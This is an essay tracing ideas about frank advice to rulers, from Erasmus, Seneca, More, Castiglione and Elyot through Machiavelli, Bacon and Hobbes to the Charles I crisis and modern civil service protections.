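Erasmus says that a country should choose its ruler as people choose a ship's helmsman, for his skill rather than his birth or looks. But most crowns were inherited, so the best a country could do was choose the prince's tutor carefully. The tutor should begin early, when the boy "does not yet realize himself a prince". What a child learns in his first years affects him most deeply, and later he will have money, luxury, freedom to do as he likes, and flatterers who sound loyal and frank. Following Plutarch, Erasmus compares corrupting a prince's mind to poisoning the fountain from which a whole city drinks.

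The tutor starts with stories. He tells the boy Aesop's fable of the beetle that nearly destroyed an eagle, lets him laugh, and then explains that it is dangerous for even the most powerful prince to provoke a humble enemy. He praises the boy in public, but only as far as the praise is true, and scolds him in private. Plutarch had given friends similar rules, but the tutor's task is different because he forms the values the boy will later use to make decisions.

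Erasmus expected much less from advisers. The historian Joanne Paul writes in Liberty Fund's series on counsel that he never really believed in counsel, because he thought European courtiers were too self-interested to give honest advice. A prince who grows up among them hears about nothing except pleasure and his own importance. Erasmus did not want princes to learn from experience either, since other people suffer for their mistakes. He imagines a young prince who rashly starts a twenty-year war, then comes to his senses and says, "I did not think."

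A good tutor, however, usually depends on a good king to appoint him. Erasmus complains that some princes take more care over a horse or a dog than over who teaches their sons, and in Plato's account Cyrus left his sons to be raised by the women and eunuchs of the palace. Tutors also have their own interests. *Erasmus and the Transformation of Early Modern Political Authority* argues that Erasmus wrote the book partly for personal gain, while seeking a profitable place as Charles's adviser and tutor. In the dedication, Erasmus tells Charles that he needs nobody's advice, least of all Erasmus's, and that no one can suspect Erasmus of flattery because Charles is too young to have done much to praise.

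Erasmus cites Seneca for his portrait of the ideal tutor, and Seneca had taught Nero from the age of about twelve. Erasmus could reply that Seneca started too late. But his theory that a good early education makes a good ruler is very hard to test if every bad ruler can be explained this way.

### Seneca on advice and values

Erasmus's preference for the tutor rested on the older question of whether advice about particular matters can help a man whose values are already wrong, or whether somebody must change his values first. Seneca discussed this in two letters to his friend Lucilius, written after he withdrew from Nero's court. He distinguished precepts, which tell someone what to do in a particular situation, from doctrines, which are general beliefs about what is good and bad.

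In *On the Value of Advice*, Seneca first sets out the case against precepts, which he takes from the Stoic philosopher Aristo. Aristo argues that if something is blocking a man's sight, you should remove it instead of wasting time telling him where to put his feet. Similarly, a miser cannot follow advice about using money well until you convince him that money is neither good nor bad, and by then he will not need the advice. Aristo concludes that precepts are useless to everybody, because only people with the right values can use them, and those people do not need them.

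Seneca rejects both halves of this. People with good values still need advice, because a man can be free of greed and still not know how to use money. They also stop noticing things they know well, and advice makes them pay attention. Advice can also help people with bad values recover their better nature, he thinks, because false beliefs usually cover it without destroying it. If the corruption is complete, he says, neither advice nor philosophy will help.

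Seneca is less hopeful in the next letter, *On the Usefulness of Basic Principles*. Precepts work only when the will is receptive. A man may know that he should fight for his country and still be too frightened to do it. Giving him precepts before removing his fear is like putting weapons beside someone whose hands are not free. In a corrupt age, Seneca says, doctrines have to root out false beliefs before precepts can do any good.

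The letters differ mainly in emphasis. In both, Seneca thinks that precepts cannot overturn someone's values by themselves but can help alongside something stronger. How much an adviser at court can achieve therefore depends on how corrupted the ruler's values are. He can remind a king who dislikes cruelty that he is being cruel, but he can do much less with Plutarch's tyrants, who considered their cruelty a virtue. An adviser may not know which kind of ruler he is dealing with until he has tried to correct him.

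### The debate in *Utopia*

Paul thinks that Erasmus and his friend Thomas More disagreed over which of Seneca's two letters was right. More was a London lawyer whom Henry VIII had recently asked to become a royal counsellor. In Book I of *Utopia* (1516), he describes meeting a fictional traveller, Raphael Hythloday, while on an embassy to Flanders. Scholars often call the character named after More "Morus", because his opinions may not be the author's. Another friend asks Hythloday why someone so learned does not serve a king. Hythloday says that he will not enslave himself to one. The friend protests that he only meant being useful to a king, but Hythloday answers that the change of word makes no difference.

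Hythloday first argues that frank advice achieves nothing at court. Most princes care more about acquiring new kingdoms than governing the ones they have. Their ministers all think themselves wise, flatter the prince's favourites, and attack any proposal that might make somebody else look wiser. When they run out of objections, they say the old ways were good enough for their ancestors. He adds that a king who has absorbed false ideas since childhood will never fully accept a philosopher's advice, as Plato found with Dionysius.

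Hythloday asks Morus to picture him in the French king's council while clever men discuss how to keep Milan, recover Naples and hire the Swiss. He would tell the king to stay at home, because France is already too large for one man to govern well. He would describe the Achorians, an imaginary people whose king conquered a second kingdom and ran both so badly that his subjects made him choose one. Hythloday asks how the council would receive such a speech, and Morus admits, "I think not very well."

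Hythloday also argues that a court will either corrupt an adviser or, if he stays honest, make him share the blame for what the others do. The adviser cannot stay silent, because courtiers have to approve openly of the worst plans, and a man who approves coldly will pass for a spy or even a traitor. Hythloday borrows a comparison from Plato's *Republic*. If a man sees a crowd happily standing in the rain and knows he cannot persuade them to come in, he will only get wet by going out to them.

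Morus argues that a good man has a duty to do as much good as he can, and that both good and evil flow from a prince over a whole nation, as if from a fountain. He agrees that nobody should give a council advice it is certain to reject, but he thinks Hythloday has chosen the wrong way to speak. A man who walks into a comedy about household servants dressed as a philosopher and recites a solemn speech to Nero will spoil the play, even if his speech is better than the actors' lines. He should take a part that fits. In the same way, an adviser should work indirectly and with tact, so that whatever he cannot make good is at least as little bad as possible. Morus compares giving up public service to abandoning a ship in a storm because one cannot control the winds.

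Both men make substantial concessions. Morus grants that Hythloday's speeches would fail, that a council has no room for speculative philosophy, and that everything cannot be right until all men are good. Hythloday grants that philosophers would gladly help kings who listened, and that no European council would adopt Utopia's institutions. Later, while arguing for the abolition of private property, he says that lesser reforms could relieve a nation's sickness without curing it. Morus had claimed little more for the indirect approach. They still disagree about whether a court will tolerate a man who works indirectly. Hythloday says it will not, and Morus never answers him because the conversation moves on to property.

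Hythloday describes one occasion when he actually gave frank advice, at a dinner in England with Cardinal Morton, the lord chancellor. A lawyer at the table praised the hanging of thieves, sometimes twenty on one gallows. Hythloday replied that death was too severe for theft and would not stop people who had no other way to live. He blamed landowners who had evicted their tenants to make room for sheep. The other guests despised his proposals until Morton showed some interest, and then they praised them. When Morton jokingly approved a jester's suggestion, they even took that seriously.

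Hythloday tells this story to show how little courtiers would value his advice. But it also shows Morton, a powerful man, listening to a blunt stranger, after which the flatterers were no longer an obstacle. Morton liked to speak sharply to petitioners to see who kept their nerve. Hythloday's argument against serving at court is much stronger where there is no one like Morton, but a philosopher who avoids all courts will not find out which ones have such a person.

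Morus's position also has a difficulty, because an adviser who believes he is making things less bad has to compare what happened with what would have happened without him, which nobody can observe. He can use the same excuse for each new compromise, and he cannot learn from Morus's comparison with a ship when to resign. Hythloday says that preachers have already used Morus's method on the teachings of Christ. When they saw that people would not live by the teachings, he says, they adapted them to the way people already lived, and people now do wrong with an easier conscience.

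### Castiglione's pleasing courtier

Baldassare Castiglione, an Italian diplomat, described a more charming version of the adviser that Morus wanted. His *Book of the Courtier* (1528) is a series of conversations at the palace of Urbino about the perfect courtier, who rides, dances, sings and does everything gracefully. In book 4 the nobleman Ottaviano Fregoso objects that many of these accomplishments would be mere vanity without a further purpose. *Dire la vérité au prince* (Fedele, 2020) examines the purpose he gives them, which is to win the prince's goodwill so that the courtier can always tell him the truth without fear of displeasing him. When the prince is inclined to do wrong, Fregoso says, the courtier should dare to contradict him and use his favour to lead him back to virtue.

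Castiglione reached this answer late. In a draft from 1520–21, the courtier's purpose was to educate the prince and make him good, much as Erasmus wanted a tutor to do. Fedele thinks the revision replaced a teacher and a passive pupil with two people in a dialogue. Fregoso traces the vices of princes to ignorance, especially ignorance of themselves, and blames courtiers for keeping the truth from them. If he is right, telling a grown prince the truth can improve his values as well as inform him. But Fregoso also says that some princes hate reason and justice because these would limit their pleasures, and such a prince might understand the truth but dislike it.

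Castiglione's courtier differs from a flatterer because he pleases the prince in order to do him good, not for his own gain. He also behaves better than Han Fei's adviser, who finds something to admire in a ruler's mean desires. A courtier who plays the lute well gives real pleasure and says nothing false about the prince, so he can become a favourite without making the prince worse. But Castiglione even allows the courtier to deceive the prince for the prince's own good, as a doctor sweetens the rim of a cup when a child has to drink bitter medicine.

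The courtier has to risk the favour he has won when he contradicts the prince, so he always has a reason to wait for a more important matter. If he never speaks up, he has done what a flatterer would have done. Until he does, the prince cannot tell whether he is a flatterer, and the courtier may not be sure himself. Nizam al-Mulk had kept the king's companions and his officials apart, but Castiglione wants the same man to amuse the prince and correct him.

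In the mid-fifteenth century, the architect and writer Leon Battista Alberti had imagined a courtier who tried something similar. In his satire *Momus*, which Fedele also discusses, the god Momus gives honest advice and loses his place in heaven. When he returns, he learns to fit his opinions and even his face to what others want, and he wins Jupiter's friendship. Once he decides he has enough honours to speak freely again, he gives Jupiter some notes on the duties of kings. Jupiter throws them into a corner and forgets them, and Momus ends up chained to a rock in the ocean. Momus is extremely insolent, so a god with better manners might have done better. But the favour Momus had won by agreeing with Jupiter did not make Jupiter willing to hear unwelcome advice.

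### Elyot on timing and freedom

Thomas Elyot, a member of More's circle, wrote about advising kings after Henry VIII had lost interest in him. According to Liberty Fund's account of his career, Henry had sent him as ambassador to Charles V, the ruler for whom Erasmus had written. Elyot was to win Charles's support for ending Henry's marriage to Catherine of Aragon, Charles's aunt. He failed, probably because he disagreed with the plan himself, and came home short of money and out of favour.

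In 1533 Elyot published *Pasquil the Playne*, a dialogue between three men who all claim to understand right timing. Pasquil is a plain speaker who has lost his place near the king because of his frankness. Gnatho, named after a parasite in a Roman comedy, is a flatterer. Harpocrates, named after a god of silence, prefers to say nothing. Gnatho thinks right timing means staying silent when advice will be unwelcome. Harpocrates would speak only when harm is imminent. Pasquil would speak when the advice can do the most good.

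Suppose a king is considering a foolish war. Pasquil would object now, while the king can still easily change his mind. Harpocrates would wait until the army was ready to march, when the king had made promises to his allies and would be ashamed to withdraw. Gnatho would wait until the king wanted to hear objections, which might be after he had lost. Pasquil has the best rule, but to follow it he must be present and judge when the king will listen. Elyot leaves the argument unresolved, because a king won over by flatterers has no place for Pasquil in his council.

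Thomas Starkey, another English humanist, was working on a dialogue about the same problem in these years. In Liberty Fund's summary, one character tells the reluctant scholar Reginald Pole that people who are too particular about time and place waste their opportunities, and that they should "let not occasion slip". After a long discussion of how to make kings listen to their councils, Pole decides to wait until Henry sends for him.

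Elyot's other dialogue of 1533, *Of the Knowledge Which Maketh a Wise Man*, uses the old story that Dionysius had Plato sold into slavery. The philosopher Aristippus, who takes the flatterer's part, asks Plato whether it was wise to speak so freely. Plato argues that he is freer than the tyrant, because Dionysius obeys his appetites, while Plato followed his reason and did his duty without letting fear stop him. For Elyot, speaking freely means disregarding what will happen to the speaker. Pasquil can accept this and still care about timing, because his rule concerns the good the advice will do the listener.

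Elyot also thought that wise advice frees a king, even if he is obliged to follow it, because it rescues him from his passions. His argument has the same weakness as Plato's argument that tyrants have no power, since any adviser can believe that he speaks for reason. Paul's *Counsel and Command in Early Modern English Thought* describes a stricter fourteenth-century distinction, drawn by Marsilius of Padua, in which advice becomes command once it comes with punishments. Marsilius compared a priest who gives counsel to a doctor, who may know exactly what a patient ought to eat but cannot punish him for eating something else.

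The story of Plato's enslavement is more useful to advisers than to rulers. It gives advisers a reason not to regret having spoken, but Dionysius learned nothing from what Plato told him.

### More and Elyot under Henry VIII

More joined Henry's council in about 1518. The following year, in *Erasmus to Ulrich von Hutten*, Erasmus wrote that More had always hated tyranny and disliked court life, and that it had taken great trouble to draw him to Henry's court, although nobody could wish for a more courteous or less demanding prince. More soon had the kind of favour that Castiglione's courtier needs. According to his son-in-law William Roper, Henry once walked with More in More's garden for an hour with an arm around More's neck. More told Roper afterwards that his head would certainly go if it could win the king a castle in France.

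More became lord chancellor in 1529, when Henry was already trying to end his marriage. More could not support this, tried to stay out of it, and resigned in 1532. Roper says that More advised Thomas Cromwell, who was becoming Henry's chief minister, to tell the king what he ought to do but never what he was able to do, because a lion that knew its own strength would be hard to rule. More later refused to swear an oath accepting Henry's new marriage and the break with Rome, and he would not explain why. Hythloday had said that courts do not let a man keep quiet, and More's prosecutors treated his silence as evidence of treason. More answered that the law takes silence as consent, but Henry had him beheaded in July 1535.

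More's death supports Hythloday's account of courts, but it does not show that More's years of service achieved nothing, since nobody knows what Henry would have done in the 1520s without him. Henry is also an awkward case for Erasmus, because he had studied under learned tutors, enjoyed the company of scholars, and received Plutarch's essay on flatterers in Erasmus's translation. Any good values his education gave him did not last through twenty-five years on the throne.

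Elyot lived until 1546 but never had much influence at court again. A few years after writing that Plato was freer than the tyrant, he hoped for a share of the land Henry was taking from the monasteries. He wrote to Cromwell, asking him to forget that Elyot and More had been friends. The friendship had gone only as far as the altar, he said, using a proverb for friendship that stops where duty to God begins.

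## Machiavelli, Bacon and Hobbes on the ruler's side of advice

More and Elyot wrote about advice as men who might have to give it to Henry VIII. Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official who lost his post when the Medici returned to power in 1512, looked at it from the ruler's side. In *The Prince*, most of which he wrote in 1513, he asks how a prince can get the truth from his advisers and still control them. Erasmus relied on a good tutor and Castiglione on a good courtier, but Machiavelli assumed that advisers would put their own interests first unless the prince prevented it.

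### Machiavelli's third course

Machiavelli begins chapter 23 by explaining that courts are full of flatterers because people are so pleased with their own affairs, and so easily deceived about them, that they can hardly defend themselves against flattery. A prince's only protection is to let people know that the truth does not offend him. But if everyone may tell him the truth, they lose respect for him. Machiavelli does not argue for this claim. He may have thought that only equals correct each other's faults, so that a prince whom anybody may correct no longer looks like a prince.

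He therefore recommends a third course, in which the prince chooses a few wise men and lets only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. He should ask them about everything, listen patiently, and then make up his own mind. He should show them that the more freely they speak, the more he favours them. If he learns that one of them has withheld the truth, he should show his anger. Once he has decided, he should listen to nobody else and stick to his decision.

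Tiberius's senators were safest when they said nothing of substance, but Machiavelli's prince makes silence dangerous too. The threat works only if the prince finds out what an adviser has hidden. He will usually have to learn it from another adviser, so he has good reason to keep several.

The rule about speaking only when asked is harder to defend. A prince cannot ask about a danger he has never heard of, so an adviser who knows that a harbour wall is crumbling must stay silent until the prince happens to ask about harbours. Machiavelli himself broke the rule when he wrote *The Prince*, which no Medici had asked for.

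Machiavelli's example of what to avoid is Maximilian I, the Holy Roman Emperor, whose court he had visited as an envoy. One of the emperor's men, Father Luca, said that Maximilian consulted nobody and yet never got his own way. Maximilian kept his plans secret, so the people around him discovered them only when he began to carry them out. They then raised objections, when changing course was most disruptive, and he gave in. He undid one day what he had done the day before, so no one could rely on his decisions. Han Fei had also told rulers to hide their wishes, but he wanted ministers to put forward their own proposals, and Maximilian asked for none.

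Machiavelli ends the chapter by arguing that good advice comes from the prince's own wisdom. He rejects some people's view that a prince who seems wise owes it to his advisers, because he thinks nobody can advise a foolish prince well. If such a prince has several counsellors, each will think of his own interests, and the prince will not know how to correct them or reconcile what they tell him.

A prince can meet this standard without being brilliant. In the previous chapter, Machiavelli says it is enough to recognise a good policy when somebody else thinks of it. He gives the example of Pandolfo Petrucci, the ruler of Siena. Everyone who knew Pandolfo's able minister, Antonio da Venafro, thought Pandolfo clever for employing him. Machiavelli agrees, because a prince who can tell good work from bad can praise the one and correct the other. But Machiavelli offers nothing to a ruler who lacks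 this ability, like the jury of boys in Plato's *Gorgias* who could not tell the doctor from the cook.

Machiavelli allows one exception. A foolish prince may happen to hand all his affairs to one very able man, who will govern well for him. But he thinks this will not last, because such a man would soon take the state for himself. The case of the king of Yan, who offered his throne to his minister Zizhi, may fit this warning, but the warning is too strong as a general law. *Royal Favourites in Spain*, by Hilt, describes how the king's favourite, called a *privado*, often strengthened the monarchy and made the country more stable. Cardinal Richelieu ran much of the French government for eighteen years and died with Louis XIII still on the throne. A minister whose authority depends entirely on the king may have more to lose than to gain by replacing him.

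### The paradox of counsel

Joanne Paul (2020), in *Machiavellian Counsel*, sees Machiavelli's conclusion as a turning point. She writes that he reversed the humanists' model, in which a wise counsellor leads the prince to virtue. In her reading, Machiavelli holds that the prince's prudence determines how good the counsel is, and that the prince should suspect his counsellors and give them no real power.

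Medieval writers had often given far more weight to the ruler's advisers. Christine de Pisan thought a country should place its hopes in the prince's counsellors more than in his wisdom. The *Secret of Secrets*, a popular book of advice that claimed to be Aristotle's letters to Alexander the Great, implied that Alexander conquered the world because Aristotle had first conquered him. In 1511 a printer produced an English version for the young Henry VIII, titled *The Governance of Kings and Princes*, which could mean either how kings govern or how others govern them.

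Paul calls the difficulty behind this pun the "paradox of counsel". English people expected a king to take advice, and his rule seemed less legitimate if he did not. After the overthrow of Richard II in 1399, his critics said he had failed to take counsel from the right people. But if a king must do what his counsellors say, they are ruling him, and if he may ignore them, it is hard to see what the requirement achieves.

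The paradox is less strict than it sounds. A patient is free to ignore his doctor, but the doctor's advice is still useful to him if he can understand the reasons for it. Advice that a king is free to reject is useless only when he is too foolish, frightened or badly informed to see its merit. But that is when he needs advice most, and others can then help him only by making him follow it. That means governing in his place, as the able minister does in Machiavelli's exception.

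England faced this problem for much of the sixteenth century. Edward VI became king at nine, and many people thought his sisters Mary and Elizabeth, as women, could not rule fully for themselves. Stronger councils seemed a sensible remedy, but as Liberty Fund's series on counsel explains, readers who had learned from Machiavelli to distrust counsellors could see them as a way for ambitious men to seize power. The *Treatise of Treasons*, a pamphlet of the early 1570s, claimed that Elizabeth ruled "but in name" and that her counsellors held the real authority.

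### Bacon on how to take advice

Francis Bacon thought a king could avoid most of these dangers by taking advice in the right way. He was a philosopher and lawyer who had been lord chancellor to James I until Parliament convicted him in 1621 of taking bribes. *Of Counsel* starts from the myth that Jupiter married Metis, whose name means counsel, and ate her when she was pregnant. Their daughter Pallas then came out of his head, fully armed. Bacon took the myth to mean that a king should let his council work on a question until it is almost ready for a decision, then take it back and make the decision appear to come from his own head. Kings could by convention blame their failures on evil counsellors, and Bacon's method also let them take credit for their ministers' successes.

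Bacon lists three dangers in taking counsel. The king's business may become public, he may look weaker, and his counsellors may advise him for their own good instead of his. On secrecy, Bacon says that a king need not tell every counsellor everything or, after asking what he should do, announce what he will do. Italian doctrine recommended small secret councils, and some French kings had used them. Bacon calls them a remedy worse than the disease, because one man who enjoys telling secrets does more harm than many who know they should keep them. But he admits that a prudent king with trustworthy men can make a small council work. Henry VII confided his most important business only to Fox and Morton, the Morton who listened to Hythloday in *Utopia*.

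Bacon thinks that a council rarely weakens a king unless one counsellor becomes too great or several combine too closely. Against self-interested advice, he relies on choosing honest men and on rivalry, since counsellors watch one another and tell the king about private schemes. He thinks the best remedy is for the king to know his counsellors as well as they know him. The counsellors should rather be "skilful in their master's business than in his nature". Han Fei had told advisers to study the ruler's mind before anything else, but Bacon thinks a counsellor who does this will end up feeding the ruler's moods.

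Much of the essay is about procedure. Bacon recommends presenting a serious matter on one day and discussing it on the next. He would staff committees with people who have no stake in the outcome instead of balancing strong partisans against each other. He prefers a square table to a long one, because a few men at the top end of a long table control the business, while a square table lets the council hear from those who sit lower down. He advises kings to take opinions both privately and in a group, since men speak more freely alone and more respectfully in company. A king should therefore usually hear junior men in private and great men in front of others.

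Bacon's last piece of advice is that a king who presides over his council should not show which way he leans when he introduces a question. If he does, his counsellors will "sing him a song of placebo", Latin for "I shall please". Piso had raised the same difficulty when he asked whether Tiberius would vote first or last. Bacon's rule is much easier to follow than Han Fei's, because the king has to hide his opinion only until the others have given theirs. He can then argue with them openly, and they can correct him. The rule will not help much if they already know his views from years of working with him.

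A king can also flatter himself. In *Of Friendship*, Bacon writes that "there is no such flatterer as is a man's self", and that the only remedy is a friend's freedom to speak. He argues that a man's feelings and habits distort his own judgement, so someone else's advice is clearer. Plutarch had also traced the problem to self-love, but Bacon is more specific about why the alternatives to a friend fail. Strict self-examination can be too painful, moral books are "a little flat and dead", and other people's faults may not resemble one's own. In *Of Counsel* he had praised books for saying plainly what counsellors are afraid to say, so he apparently trusted them more about policy than about character.

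Talking also helps a man think, even when the listener has nothing to offer. Bacon says a man becomes wiser through an hour's conversation than through a day's meditation, and would do better to talk to a statue than keep his thoughts to himself. Charles the Bold, the fifteenth-century duke of Burgundy, told nobody his secrets, least of all the ones that troubled him most. The chronicler Commynes, who had served him, believed this secrecy damaged the duke's mind in later life.

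Kings struggle to find such friends because they have no equals. They have to raise a subject almost to their own level, and Bacon's Roman examples show the risk. Sulla promoted Pompey, who told him that more people worship the rising sun than the setting one. Decimus Brutus was close enough to Julius Caesar to talk him into attending the senate on the day of his murder. Bacon argues that these rulers were too hard and selfish to have raised their friends out of kindness, so they must have needed a friend badly.

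Bacon also warns against taking advice on different matters from different people. He says that few people except a true friend will give advice that does not serve some purpose of their own, and that even a well-meaning adviser who knows only part of a man's affairs may be like a doctor who cures the disease and kills the patient. This is a reasonable objection to relying on separate specialists. But a single friend who knows all the king's business is very likely to become the over-great counsellor that Bacon warns against in the other essay, and he does not say how a king can have such a friend and prevent this.

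### Favourites and the quarrel over Charles I's counsel

Bacon published the final versions of both essays in 1625, in an edition of *The Essays* that he dedicated to just such a friend, George Villiers, duke of Buckingham. Buckingham had been the favourite of James I and kept his position under James's son, Charles I. He held many offices, including lord high admiral, master of the horse, warden of the Cinque Ports and privy counsellor. Bacon tells him in the dedication that his good name will last.

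The House of Commons attacked Buckingham the next year. A naval expedition had failed, and Sir John Eliot asked why its general had stayed at home and sent a deputy. According to Rushworth's *Historical Collections*, another member said that "all the Kings Council rides upon one Horse" and wanted the king to have many counsellors, none of them flatterers. When the Commons impeached Buckingham in May, their first charge was that a young and inexperienced man had collected offices that each needed an able person's full attention, which discouraged others who might have earned those offices. Hilt's article includes the advice to discount at least half of the bad things people say about favourites, and the Commons had reasons to exaggerate. But this charge did not depend on Buckingham's motives, because even an honest favourite would have left Charles with few independent sources of advice.

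The convention of blaming evil counsellors would have let Charles sacrifice Buckingham and keep his own reputation, but he told the Commons that Buckingham had acted on his orders. The *Documents relating to the Impeachment of the Duke of Buckingham* include his statement "certain it is that I did command him". His spokesman, the lord keeper, added that the attack on Buckingham wounded the honour and judgement of Charles and his father. Charles's answer was loyal and probably truthful, but it left critics of royal policy with nobody to criticise except the king.

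The lord keeper also told the Commons that Charles knew the difference "betwixt Council and Controlling". He had a point, because the Commons had voted Charles money for his war but would not bring in the bill until he had answered their complaints, so he could not reject their advice without losing the money. The Commons replied that Parliament had always had the right to question powerful men, and that without it no private person or royal servant would dare to accuse a great officer. Charles dissolved Parliament to save Buckingham, but an assassin killed the duke in 1628. The London Review of Books' *The World of the Favourite* reports a contemporary remark that there was now nobody "to impute our faults unto".

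Charles ruled without Parliament from 1629 until 1640. On 1 June 1642, when both sides were preparing for war, Parliament sent him the Nineteen Propositions, in which it demanded the right to approve his privy counsellors, his chief officers and even the people who educated his children. Only Parliament would handle the public business that belonged to it. The privy council would have between fifteen and twenty-five members, and other acts of state would be valid only if a majority of them agreed and signed. Parliament still called this "advice", but the king could not have acted on state business without it.

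Two of Charles's supporters, Colepeper and Falkland, drafted his reply, according to the reference entry *Nineteen Propositions*. In the text that Rushworth printed, Charles says that people might still kiss his hand and carry swords and maces before him, but he would be only "the Picture, but the Sign of a King". He wanted counsellors, not tutors or guardians. He would always consider what his councils advised, but would treat "their Advices as Advices, not as Commands".

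Parliament's two Houses proposed laws, and Charles had to decide whether to accept them. His most persuasive argument was that it was unreasonable for him to take advice about a proposal only from the people who had made it. He claimed the freedom that any member of Parliament had to consult anyone, "known or unknown, sworn or unsworn", without danger to the person who answered. Parliament had good reason to fear secret advisers after Buckingham, but its remedy would have given the king a single source of advice. Charles would not say that Parliament itself was disloyal. Just as subjects had for centuries blamed bad advisers for misleading kings, he blamed the propositions on the "evil Counsels of ambitious turbulent Spirits" who had misled Parliament.

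Henry Parker, the most influential writer on Parliament's side, argued that Parliament was the kingdom's greatest council and had no private interests to distort its judgement. He concluded that Parliament could override a king misled by self-interested counsellors, and even raise an army. Fighting began that summer, and Parliament's supporters executed Charles in 1649. In Liberty Fund's account, Paul calls the breakdown over counsel an underappreciated cause of the war. That seems right, although the Nineteen Propositions also covered Catholics, church reform and control of the militia, and Charles could hardly have settled those disputes by choosing better advisers.

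### Hobbes on command and counsel

Thomas Hobbes spent the English Civil War in Paris and published *Leviathan* in 1651. He thought a country could have peace only under one undivided sovereign, either a monarch or an assembly. In chapter 25, *Of Counsell*, he complains that people confuse counsel with command because both use the words "Do this". Someone who gives a command offers no reason except his own will. Hobbes believes that everybody wills what is good for himself, so he concludes that a command serves the speaker. Someone who gives counsel offers reasons based on the hearer's benefit. By this definition, Jesus gave his disciples a command when he said "Go into the village and untie the donkey", but he gave counsel when he said "Sell all you have and give it to the poor", because he promised treasure in heaven to those who did so.

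Hobbes draws several rules from these definitions. A man can have a duty to obey a command but not to follow advice, since only he will suffer if he ignores it. If he promises to follow it, it becomes a command. Nobody has a right to be another man's counsellor, because insisting on it suggests that he wants something for himself. Parliament's claim in 1642 fails under this rule. Hobbes also says that a sovereign who asks for advice cannot fairly punish the adviser for it, whatever it is, because he asked for it. For centuries, the citizens of Athens had punished speakers whose advice they had asked for. Hobbes's sovereign answers to nobody, so an adviser whom he punishes unfairly has no remedy.

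Hobbes's definitions do not distinguish command from counsel cleanly. A general who orders his men out of a burning building is commanding them for their own good. And if every voluntary act aims at some good for the person who does it, so does giving advice. Hobbes partly avoids this problem by saying that a counsellor professes to seek the hearer's good, "whatsoever he intendeth". By this definition, even a flatterer gives counsel if he claims to seek his patron's good, so Hobbes needs further conditions to separate good counsellors from bad ones.

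Hobbes's first condition is that a counsellor's interests must not conflict with those of the person he advises. The counsellor must also reason clearly and briefly, without metaphors that stir up passion. Hobbes distrusts anyone who presses his advice hard, because he thinks vehemence shows private interest. Even if such a man's advice is good, Hobbes compares him to a judge who gives a just verdict for a bribe. This is a useful warning about Plutarch's busy, eager flatterer. But people also speak strongly when the danger is great, so the warning is unfair to Wei Zheng, who repeatedly refused to sign an order he thought would ruin the country.

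Hobbes also expects a good counsellor to know the subject through long experience and study. If the subject has exact rules, as building has in geometry, someone who knows the rules gives better advice than someone who has only experience. To advise on foreign affairs, a counsellor must have seen the relevant letters, treaties and intelligence. Since the sovereign chooses who can see these, Hobbes concludes that outsiders have no good advice to offer. This reasoning lets a ruler withhold information from critics and then dismiss them as ignorant.

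Finally, Hobbes wants the sovereign to hear his advisers separately. In an assembly, many people vote with an eloquent speaker, or are afraid to contradict the others or look slow. Some have interests opposed to the public's, and their passions spread through the group. Others want applause for their learning. A sovereign who hears one man at a time can interrupt him, test his reasons and keep the matter secret. Hobbes compares this sovereign to a tennis player with good partners, each in his proper place. A ruler who decides alone does next best, like a player without partners. One who depends on a council's majority does worst, like a player whose partners push him around the court in a wheelbarrow while they disagree about where to go.

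His point about conformity is strong. Suppose a king asks five advisers a yes-or-no question and each is right two times out of three. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 79 per cent of the time. If the other four copy the first speaker, the majority will be right only as often as he is, about 67 per cent of the time. Parker had trusted Parliament because it had many members, but having more members improves a group's judgment only to the extent that they think for themselves.

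Paul argues that Hobbes made counsel "essentially trivial" by subjecting it completely to the sovereign. Hobbes did take away its power to bind, but he also says that counsellors serve the state in place of memory and thought, which is not a trivial role. His method of hearing counsellors separately makes the ruler the only person who hears everything, so he has to notice every contradiction himself. In *Kalila wa-Dimna*, the jackal destroyed the ox by talking to the lion in private, where the ox could not answer him. Bacon's practice of hearing advisers both separately and together takes longer, but it gives them a chance to expose one another's lies.

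## Civil servants, yes-men and what modern studies show

In Hobbes's account, an adviser whom the sovereign punished unfairly had no remedy. In the nineteenth century, some governments began to provide one by employing officials whom a minister could overrule but not easily dismiss. In the twentieth century, economists and psychologists began to study why subordinates agree with their superiors and how this affects the superiors. They mostly studied companies, volunteers and hypothetical dictators, because few real rulers take part in research.

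### Officials with secure posts

In early nineteenth-century Britain, ministers and their friends gave out government jobs as favours. Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan complained in an official 1854 report that the civil service attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable". They wanted young men to enter by competitive examination, earn promotion by merit, and keep their posts when the government changed. Such officials would be subordinate to ministers but independent enough to advise and sometimes influence them.

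American presidents used to replace thousands of officials with their own supporters. After a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield in 1881, Congress passed the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced examinations for about a tenth of federal posts. A 1912 law allowed superiors to dismiss officials in such posts only if doing so would make the service more efficient.

Reformers in both countries cared more about incompetence and corruption than about frank advice, but a secure post also makes frank advice less risky. Wei Zheng had told Taizong that some officials kept silent for fear of losing their salaries. A permanent official who contradicts a minister keeps his salary and will probably outlast the minister.

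Machiavelli had recommended nearly the opposite. In *The Prince*, he tells a ruler to give his minister so much wealth and honour that the minister fears any change. Patapan, in *Machiavellian Advisors*, thinks this anticipates performance indicators and limited contracts. These arrangements keep an adviser loyal by making him dependent, but they also give him more to lose by being frank.

An official who is hard to remove needs to know when to stop objecting. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber said that an official who thinks an order is wrong should say so, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. His reason was that the politician, not the official, must take public responsibility for the decision. Xunzi would have called such an official a flatterer if the order was harmful.

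In Britain, the senior official in a department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If he thinks a minister's plan is wasteful or improper, he can put his objection on record by asking for a written order before going ahead. In 1991 Tim Lankester, who ran the overseas aid department, objected to paying for a dam at Pergau in Malaysia because it was a bad use of aid money. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, gave him a written order, and Lankester paid. The dispute later became public, and in 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. Lankester's objection embarrassed the people who had overruled him, but he had been able to make it safely, and he went on to head the Department for Education.

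A minister who cannot dismiss an official can still leave him out of meetings, block his promotion, or listen to political advisers instead. Patapan notes that scholars have begun to describe such advisers as a "third element" in executive government and to ask whether they politicise the bureaucracy. Universities have a similar problem. According to the teaching website Living Economics, tenure protects controversial ideas, and also some idle professors, but scholars may still write "yes papers" to please the colleagues who review for journals.

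Job security also protects officials who obstruct their superiors. Officials whom an elected leader cannot remove may delay policies that voters chose and present their own preferences as impartial advice. President Trump made this complaint in January 2025, when he ordered changes that would make officials with influence over policy easier to dismiss. The complaint can be fair, but the power to dismiss obstructive officials also lets a leader dismiss one who has only brought him bad news.

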